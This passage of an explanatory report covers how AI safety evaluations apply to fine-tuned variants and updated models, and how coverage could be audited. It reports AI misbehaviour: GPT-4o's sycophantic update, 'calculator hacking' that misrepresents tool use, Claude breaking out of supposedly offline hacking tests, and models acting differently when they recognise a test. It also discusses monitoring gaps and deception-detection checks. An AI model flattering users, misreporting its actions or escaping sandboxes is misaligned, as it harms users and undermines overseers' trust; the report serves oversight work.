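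### What counting derivatives does to the fraction

*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) retrieved records for 834,963 models on Hugging Face and found 50,465 that were fine-tuned with adapters, small sets of extra weights that work alongside the original ones. This is a minimum for the number of fine-tuned models, because people also fine-tune without adapters. The count covers all parent models, so it doesn't show how many variants any one leading model has.

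If a plain count included even some of the adapter models, they would make up most of it. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of 857 Chinese releases, or 3.6%. If a tenth of the adapter models, about 5,047, were built from those releases and none had published results, the share would fall to 31 of 5,904, or 0.5%, even though the nine companies had done the same testing.

The type of evaluation matters even more. Suppose a developer releases an open model and other people publish 1,000 variants of it. The developer has tested the original's refusals and run a worst-case test in biology, but nobody has tested the variants.

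| Evaluation | Strict coverage | Inherited coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, with a worst-case test | 1/1,001 (0.1%) | 1,001/1,001 (100%) |
| Refusals, on the original only | 1/1,001 (0.1%) | 1/1,001 (0.1%) |

The 100% figure holds only if the worst-case test was thorough enough. Inherited coverage for refusals stays at 0.1% because fine-tuning can change refusals so much.

Reporting third-party variants separately from the developer's own deployments is clearer. Otherwise, a company that releases its weights could have near-zero evaluation coverage simply because its model is popular. Weighting variants by downloads would also reduce this distortion.

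### Whether variants need their own evaluations

Several of these studies call for more testing of variants. The paper on robotic health attendants recommends making safety evaluation a mandatory part of developing medical models. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card showing where a model and its safety training came from and how the model behaved in tests. They point out that the disclosure rules in the EU and California mainly apply to models above very high thresholds of training compute, which would leave out most small variants.

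The opposing view is that most variants add little risk. The best evidence for it is OpenAI's worst-case test, in which an expert team with a large budget couldn't get gpt-oss to outperform o3 overall. A company that fine-tunes the model to write product descriptions is therefore very unlikely to do so by accident. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing gpt-oss added little risk compared with the open models already available, but they didn't argue that variants need no testing.

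They also warned against relying only on comparisons with existing models. Suppose the danger threshold is a score of 60 and the best open model scores 50. Five releases in a row that each add two points would reach the threshold, even though each developer could truthfully call its contribution small. Developers should therefore compare the worst-case result with a fixed threshold as well as with other models.

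Both views are right about different harms. A good worst-case test of the original model is more useful than thousands of separate tests of harmless variants for assessing help with biological weapons, but it can't replace testing the variant itself for refusals and clinical errors. Whoever deploys the variant to patients or customers is best placed to run those tests. A variant trained specifically for hacking or virology also needs a capability test, unless the worst-case test covered that kind of training.

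## Changes made after release

Fine-tuned variants usually have their own names, but a developer can also change a product without renaming it. The system card may then describe a configuration that customers can no longer use.

### What can change under one name

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and its separate *ChatGPT release notes* show how many parts of a configuration can change.

| Part | Change in 2026 |
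|---|---|
| Weights (probably) | GPT-5.5 Instant got a new response style on May 28 |
| System prompt | GPT-5.2 Instant became more conversational on January 22 |
| Computing budget | GPT-5.2 Thinking got less time to think on January 10 |
| Scaffolding | GPT-6 Pro gained agents that work in parallel on October 16 |
| Choice of model | On September 14, ChatGPT began to stop switching Plus and Pro users automatically to a reasoning model, except for safety |
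| Default permissions | From September 14, ChatGPT could by default use newly connected health data without asking each time |

The first row has "probably" in it because the note on GPT-5.5 Instant describes how the answers will read but doesn't specify what OpenAI changed. New weights are the most likely explanation because the update also reached business customers, who normally write their own system prompts.

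Changes to safety filters are harder to spot. If OpenAI tightened or loosened the monitoring that can pause Astra's conversations, customers might notice only a change in how often they were interrupted.

One name can also cover several models. When OpenAI added "GPT-6" to ChatGPT's chat tab in October, Plus subscribers got GPT-6 Sol, free users got GPT-6 Luna, and the Pro setting used Astra. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March, conversations that had used it continued on newer models.

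Some changes are accidental. When OpenAI shortened two of GPT-5.2's thinking settings on January 10, it unintentionally shortened a third, which it took 25 days to restore. This mistake probably added little risk of misuse, but accidentally lengthening a setting would have given users a stronger system that no one had decided to release.

### Which changes get a safety document

OpenAI's model notes list at least seven changes between January 10 and May 28, 2026, to models that kept their names. Three changes were to thinking time, one was to a system prompt, and three were to how Instant models answer. None of the seven entries includes a safety result.

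GPT-5.5 Instant had safety results at launch. In the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published on May 5, OpenAI treated an Instant model as High in biology and cybersecurity for the first time. It changed the model 23 days later. Hall's *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT’s most-used model works again, details here* reports a further update, which OpenAI said made the model "much more fun to talk to". A livelier tone is unlikely to change what the model knows about biology, so the biology results probably still apply, but results on flattery or emotional dependence might not.

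OpenAI has since published separate documents for some updates. Its *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update for Sol and Luna, another for Luna dated October 29, and an addendum for the new GPT-6.1 Terra. Luna therefore got two documents in a month under the same name. The page's recent entries include none for GPT-6 Pro's new parallel agents, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI tested them separately. The same is true of some earlier Pro models.

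Outsiders can count only the changes that a developer announces or that users notice. OpenAI expected its best-known faulty update to have a subtle effect, so the company did not announce it in advance.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

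According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward in reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

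OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch:

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| Expert spot checks | Open-ended conversations with experienced staff | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
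| Trial with a small group of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but launch reviews did not yet include their work. The company gave good figures more weight than a few testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

The update began rolling out on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI saw from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap, telling the model to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" (Willison, 2025). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

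This update went through OpenAI's standard checks but was not tested for sycophancy, so whether it counts as evaluated depends on which tests the count requires. Running the same checks for longer might not have helped. In the user trial, people talked with the sycophantic model, but OpenAI measured whether they liked it, so a trial ten times as large would probably have produced the same misleading answer with more confidence.

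OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let problems such as deception or an unhealthy personality block a launch. It has kept at least part of its broader promise to test more behaviour. In its GPT-5.1 addendum that November, OpenAI described new standard tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with people showing signs of psychosis or mania. It had also promised to list known limitations when announcing small updates, but its 2026 notes on updates to GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant mention only improvements.

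### When only the instructions change

xAI's chatbot Grok failed twice in 2025 after changes that left its weights alone. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on the social network X at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14. Grok then began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February.

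Whoever edited Grok's prompt in May bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to add stricter checks, set up a 24-hour team to monitor for incidents, and publish its prompts.

The July failure had a different cause, an update to the code behind Grok that brought back a set of old instructions late on July 7. Grok began posting antisemitic messages. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the chatbot off, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI then experimented with the instructions to find the harmful ones. These included telling Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", according to the statement that Willison quotes.

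Testing Grok's weights before July couldn't have predicted this, and neither could reviewing the prompt xAI meant to use. A useful test would have sent realistic posts through the new code and checked the replies. Publishing the prompts didn't help outsiders either. Willison found that the instruction about political correctness was missing from the published history, and recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically.

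In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of Congress asked xAI whether its evaluations before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs.

A similar case from 2026 affected the quality of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, rather than its safety. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three changes:

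- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to reduce delays. It reversed this after 34 days.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made Claude forgetful. It fixed this after 15 days.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. It removed this after four days.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. The instruction had gone through weeks of internal testing without a problem, but when Anthropic later investigated the complaints with a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. The three changes also affected different customers at different times, so the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation.

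Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and measures the effect of individual lines. A developer can therefore test small changes routinely, at least for one product and for abilities that automated tests can measure.

### Predicting behaviour from past conversations

A fixed test set covers only the situations that its authors thought of. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, describes a way to draw test cases from what users actually ask. The method, called Deployment Simulation, works as follows:

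1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model and removes identifying details.
2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and discards the old model's reply.
3. The new model writes its own reply.
4. Automated graders count known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate automated audit looks for new ones.
5. After launch, the same graders examine real conversations to see whether the forecasts were right.

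OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and lying about the use of tools. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) found that simulating deployment was better at detecting large changes in misbehaviour than small ones. In 13 comparable cases where the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7.

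A tougher benchmark was the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and no better overall, but it was more accurate in eight of the 11 cases where the rate had changed substantially. It therefore seems more useful for warning of a change than for measuring rates precisely. OpenAI finalised the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real results, but the forecasts used an improvement to the method made after the model's release.

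The simulated conversations were also realistic. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all traditional evaluations. Realism matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents the calculation as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. OpenAI has since made simulated tools far more realistic in work on 120,000 coding sessions by its employees.

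The method has other limits:

- It can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.
- The main study left out business and programming traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.
- It simulates one reply at a time, so it could miss problems that build up over a long exchange.
- Old conversations don't show what people will do with a new tool.

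Williams and colleagues also compared misbehaviour rates from week to week while a model was in service. Rates typically varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, though the biggest differences were between models. Changes to system prompts and in how people used the product may account for some of the weekly variation. A test from launch day may be a poor guide to behaviour a few months later, even if the product's name hasn't changed.

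Deployment Simulation might not have stopped the GPT-4o update. The simulated conversations would probably have included sycophantic replies, but a grader or audit would still have had to recognise sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI says its audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. That is encouraging, but it is a single success that OpenAI established only afterwards.

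### Retesting and monitoring

A full evaluation after every update would cost too much. The realistic alternative is to run a short, fixed set of tests on each update and monitor it after release.

Suppose a product handles 100 million conversations a day, and an update introduces a fault that appears in one in 10,000. A fixed set of 3,000 test conversations has only a 26% chance of containing even one case:

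1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

The fault affects 10,000 conversations a day if the developer releases the update to everyone, but only about 100 if it starts with 1% of users. If the old version had the same fault half as often, the monitors would normally find about 50 cases a day in a group that size, give or take seven, so 100 would stand out immediately. A gradual release with monitoring would therefore find a fault that the fixed tests would probably miss, and would limit the damage.

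In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of its o4-mini model that it had released to improve the length of the model's answers. Automated monitoring had detected more flagged content within a week of the release. A tester might reasonably have thought that a change to answer length needed no safety evaluation.

Monitoring can therefore replace much of the retesting for faults that are fairly common, cause limited harm each time, and are easy to reverse. It can also find problems that nobody thought to test for. But it works only if the monitors measure the right thing, as OpenAI's user trial of GPT-4o shows, and if the developer can see the product in use. Some checks depend on reading a model's reasoning, so they could fail if future models' reasoning is harder to read.

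Monitoring often catches rare and severe harms too late. If a fault appears in one in 10 million conversations, a 1% release would produce one case every ten days on average. Restoring the previous version can't undo the harm if the model has already given useful help with a biological weapon, or if an agent has leaked a customer's files or deleted a database. Such cases are also too rare to appear reliably in Deployment Simulation's samples, so developers still need tests that deliberately try to provoke them.

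The amount of retesting should depend on what the update could change. A change in tone probably needs only a short set of tests for refusals, sycophancy and emotional reliance, followed by a gradual release. If the update adds agents, tools or thinking time, the developer should also repeat the relevant dangerous capability tests before release. If it gives the model a new default permission, the developer should test how the model uses it. For example, if ChatGPT no longer has to ask before using someone's health records, testers should check whether it mentions a diagnosis in an email to that person's employer.

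## How coverage could be measured and audited

Outsiders can usually calculate only a range for coverage, but a developer could be much more precise because storing weights, running servers and billing customers all create records. An auditor with access to those records could remove most of the uncertainty by counting deployments.

No frontier developer is known to have had an audit of this kind, but many of the components exist, and most of the others are routine in accounting, software or ecology.

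### An audit in five steps

1. The developer lists every configuration that did real work during a stated period, for its own staff or for anyone else.
2. It links each configuration to its tests by a fingerprint of the weights and settings.
3. It classifies each configuration as tested, inherited or untested for a named evaluation.
4. An auditor checks a random sample of these classifications.
5. The developer publishes the totals, without the secret details, and the auditor confirms them.

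Making a complete list of deployments is hard. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during hacking tests that were supposed to have no internet access, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company noticed the gap in August because it was assembling files for METR, an outside organization. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. These were test records, not a list of deployments, but a company listing its deployment configurations in good faith could easily leave some out in the same way.

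The fingerprint in step 2 would be a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one weight gives a different one. If the test records and the server records both include the hash, an auditor can confirm that the weights match without handling them. A single hash for the whole configuration would change whenever somebody corrected a typo in the system prompt, so it is more practical to hash the weights, prompt, tools, scaffolding and safeguards separately. The auditor can then see which part differs.

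A product may also behave differently from what its settings indicate. A blog post for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months. A fingerprint of the intended settings might have matched the whole time. Auditors should therefore also send some requests through the live product to check whether its filters respond.

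In step 3, a configuration counts as tested only if the evaluation ran on a matching fingerprint. It counts as inherited only if it has a tested relative, a written reason why the differences don't matter for this evaluation, and a condition that ends the inheritance, such as "valid while the time limit stays under one hour". Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar rule for audit findings in general, which they think can become misleading within days or weeks. Findings would lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, and automated monitoring would detect configuration changes.

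The invented developer with 40 configurations could publish this:

| Group | Tested | Inherited | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public products | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Customers' fine-tuned variants | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Internal-only models | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The table reveals no names, scores or methods. The developer could also publish a hash of the full list every month, so that an auditor who saw the list a year later could recompute the hash and confirm that nobody had changed an entry.

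| Part of the audit | What exists | What is only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| List | Developers' internal records | A complete register of configurations |
| Fingerprint | Hashing, which is standard in software | Using it to tie deployed configurations to safety tests |
| Classification | Explanations of some inherited results in system cards | A label and an end condition for every configuration |
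| Random check | Sampling, which is routine in financial audits | Applying it to safety tests |
| Totals | Nothing comparable | Regular publication, confirmed by an auditor |

### Illustration: a sample of 59

Suppose a developer marks 1,000 configurations as tested. An auditor picks 59 at random, examines the records for each, and finds a valid test every time. If 5% of the list lacked a valid test, each pick would have a 95% chance of being fine, and the chance that all 59 were fine would be:

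0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%

That is below 5%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the configurations on the list, or fewer than 50, lack a valid test. With a sample of 58, the figure would be 5.1%, which is slightly too high to support that claim.

The sample hardly needs to grow with the list, and 59 would also be enough for 10,000 configurations. Short lists need somewhat smaller samples: 45 for 100 configurations and 31 for 40, though with only 40 the auditor may as well check them all.

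If one of the 59 has no valid test, the auditor can claim only that fewer than about 8% lack one. Drawing new samples until one has no failures doesn't justify the stronger claim. To allow for one failure and still make that claim, the auditor has to plan for 93 picks from the start.

Random sampling is poor at finding a single dangerous exception. If one of the 1,000 configurations is very good at hacking and wrongly marked as tested, a sample of 59 has a 5.9% chance of including it. The auditor should therefore check all of the most capable configurations and sample only the rest.

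### Illustration: two incomplete lists

An auditor who samples only from the register, the developer's list of its configurations, will miss any configuration that isn't listed. To estimate how many are missing, the auditor can compare the register with a second list, using a method from ecology for counting fish in a lake.

Suppose the register holds 40 configurations, the server logs show 30, and 24 appear in both. The register therefore contains 24 of the 30 in the logs, or 80%. If it contains the same share of all configurations, the total is:

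40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different configurations, so about four of the estimated 50 appear in neither. Chance alone could shift the estimated total by about five in either direction. If the invented developer's list of 40 configurations were such a register, and nobody had tested the ten missing from it, strict coverage would fall from 4/40 (10%) to 4/50 (8%).

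The method assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that a configuration's presence in one doesn't affect its chance of being in the other. That assumption may well fail. A research team in a hurry might skip the register and also run its model on a separate cluster that doesn't send logs to the main system. If 24 configurations were missing from both lists for such reasons, the true total would be 70, but the formula would still give 50. The estimate would also be too low if somebody had compiled the register from the logs, because that would inflate the overlap.

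The estimate can also be too high if staff register by hand only the models that the logs don't capture, which shrinks the overlap, or if the two lists use different names for one model. If the auditor failed to recognise four of the 24 matches, the estimate would be 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. Fingerprints would prevent most of these mistakes.

A third list helps, especially one kept for a different purpose. Records of how many chips each team used are a good candidate, because even a model missing from a safety register needs hardware to run. Even with a third list, the auditor would not detect a model that a company deliberately hid from every list it provided.

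### Standards for reporting the tests

An auditor who finds a record of a test still needs to know what the test involved. Three published formats would each provide part of that information.

| Format | What it covers | Use in a coverage audit | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks in a system card | Showing whether a test was informative | Other risks, human trials and red teaming |
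| Evaluation Cards | Public results on benchmarks of all kinds | Matching results to models | Anything unpublished |
| The IAPS guide | Risks from models in internal use | Recording internal models and their safeguards | Models that aren't the riskiest |

STREAM is the most detailed about individual tests. Reed and colleagues examined three reports from spring 2025, which between them at least partly met 16 of its 23 criteria but fully met only eight. None met the other seven, which include giving an example question and stating what result would have disproved the conclusion. Individually, for their best-documented evaluations, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, OpenAI's report on o3 11 of 20, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro 5 of 19.

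These reports predate STREAM, so they show how developers reported before the standard existed, not whether they ignored it. They were also among the most detailed of their time, so most other developers would probably have scored lower.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers couldn't see how it compared with experts. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores to Google's chart and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. STREAM also sensibly lets a developer leave out a sensitive detail and still get credit if a third party attests to it.

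Evaluation Cards is a working tool that covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks and traces each score to the exact benchmark, subset and scoring rule. Reuel and colleagues built it so that a partly completed card is still useful. Most cards are far from complete, with a median of 10.7% of the documentation fields filled in for each benchmark. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a result, outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the settings needed to rerun the test and developers supplied none. An audit could fill many of those gaps, since the developer must have known its settings when it ran the test.

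The guide by Maheshwari and colleagues, published by the think tank IAPS, gives companies one format for the internal-use reports that California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice call for. It recommends a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Signs that an employee might misuse the model would go mainly to regulators, in confidence. A company could attach its full register of internal models to the same confidential report and publish only the totals.

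### Who could do the audit

An internal audit team works for the company but reports directly to its board. Such teams are standard in banks and listed companies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models, of the systems around them, and of a company's governance. Audits of models are the most direct, but they cost the most, interfere most with releases and go out of date fastest. Audits of logging, access controls and monitoring cost less and stay valid longer, and people with ordinary IT audit experience can do much of the work.

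Most of a coverage audit belongs to that cheaper category, because comparing a register with server logs doesn't require expertise in virology. Experts are needed only to judge whether a test was any good or whether a result can carry over. A company could therefore combine its own audit staff with outside specialists, an arrangement that Gomez and colleagues call co-sourcing. It would also have to repeat the audit often. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would be about three releases behind before the next one.

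Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for outside audits. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice. At level 2, auditors get more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. A coverage audit would need at least level 2. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

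Outside evaluators have traditionally tested one model shortly before its release. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR instead assessed whole companies. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, which is close to the schedule a coverage audit needs, but it did not set out to count configurations.

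Embedded assessors could look further into how a company works. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover all deployments. An assessor can't check such procedures by prompting a model.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends that embedded assessors work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and have the same access as company staff who do similar work. At a minimum, the assessors would examine the monitoring of internal agents, those agents' permissions, and model alignment. Someone with this access could also count how many configurations have been tested, though the paper does not include this in its minimum.

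### Access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies promised embedded assessment in September 2026 and gave details that autumn.

| Assessor and company | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Six people with employee-like access | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitoring planned | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
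| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, with redactions on request |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | Nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

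Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on October 15 and also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. METR's team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't block their conclusions.

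OpenAI announced its four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access is narrower than the "employee-like" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

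Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work.

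The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models is the term that would most restrict a coverage audit. The full findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee could learn that an evaluation had missed some internal models without the public finding out. An exception for totals would solve much of this problem. For example, reporting that six of nine internal models went through the evaluation before staff used them would reveal little about any one model.

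### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

On October 20, 2026, METR published a review of the section of Anthropic's August Risk Report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 15. The models it considered included an unreleased one slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of that report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and began it before METR had employee-like access. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training.

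They could not rule out that the models were misaligned, and called the report "far from adequate" for doing so confidently. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review shows that a high coverage figure might mean little. Even if Anthropic had run its alignment evaluations on all its models, for 100% coverage, METR would still have doubted whether those evaluations would detect a problem.

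Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. In November, METR had more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and listed which kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

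In an earlier review, METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". Coverage auditors could make the same mistake with missing test records, so they should report these separately from both passes and gaps.

### Cost, secrecy and independence

Checking records takes far less work than running tests. If an auditor needs three hours for each configuration, a sample of 59 takes 177 hours, or about 22 working days. Building the register and setting up automatic fingerprint recording will probably take more work, but the developer has to do this only once. Skilled evaluators are harder to find than funding, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that embedded assessment will need many more of them.

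Developers may reasonably want secrecy, but mostly for details that a coverage figure doesn't need. Even a total can be sensitive, since competitors might infer from a sudden rise in the number of internal models that a launch is near. The developer could publish such figures a few months late or in bands, such as "5 to 9 models". A published hash can also reveal a setting that has only a few possible values, because anyone can hash each value and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number before hashing, and can give that number to the auditor.

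Independence is harder to arrange. METR says it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but that companies have given it access and tokens. SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and that METR's staff are too close to Anthropic. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

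These are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator. They are weaker reasons to expect it to flatter Anthropic, because METR published its unfavourable findings in October while the company held a veto. But one good result doesn't protect the next auditor who depends on a company's goodwill. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. They also want a separate body to audit the auditors.

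Laws could make model access less dependent on goodwill. In November 2026, the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in regulation in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

### The incentive to run many weak tests

If investors and regulators tracked coverage, the easiest way for a developer to raise it would be to run a simple test on every configuration. The hypothetical developer could give its 36 remaining configurations a ten-question refusal test in an afternoon and announce that 100% of its configurations had gone through a safety evaluation. It might also cut back on slow expert studies to pay for more of these tests.

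Naming the evaluation helps because readers can then discount a figure of 100% that rests only on a refusal quiz. The auditor should also choose or approve the evaluation before the count begins. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors be able to set their own criteria and protect them from gaming.

An auditor can also check whether an evaluation detects what it is meant to detect. A dangerous capability evaluation can be run on a model known to have the capability, with its refusals removed. If a model that can write working attacks scores 10% on a hacking evaluation, a 10% score from another model is no evidence that it is safe. For an alignment evaluation, the auditor could use a model that researchers have trained to deceive, and see whether the evaluation detects the deception. An evaluation that fails such a check would not count towards coverage, however many configurations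 had gone through it.
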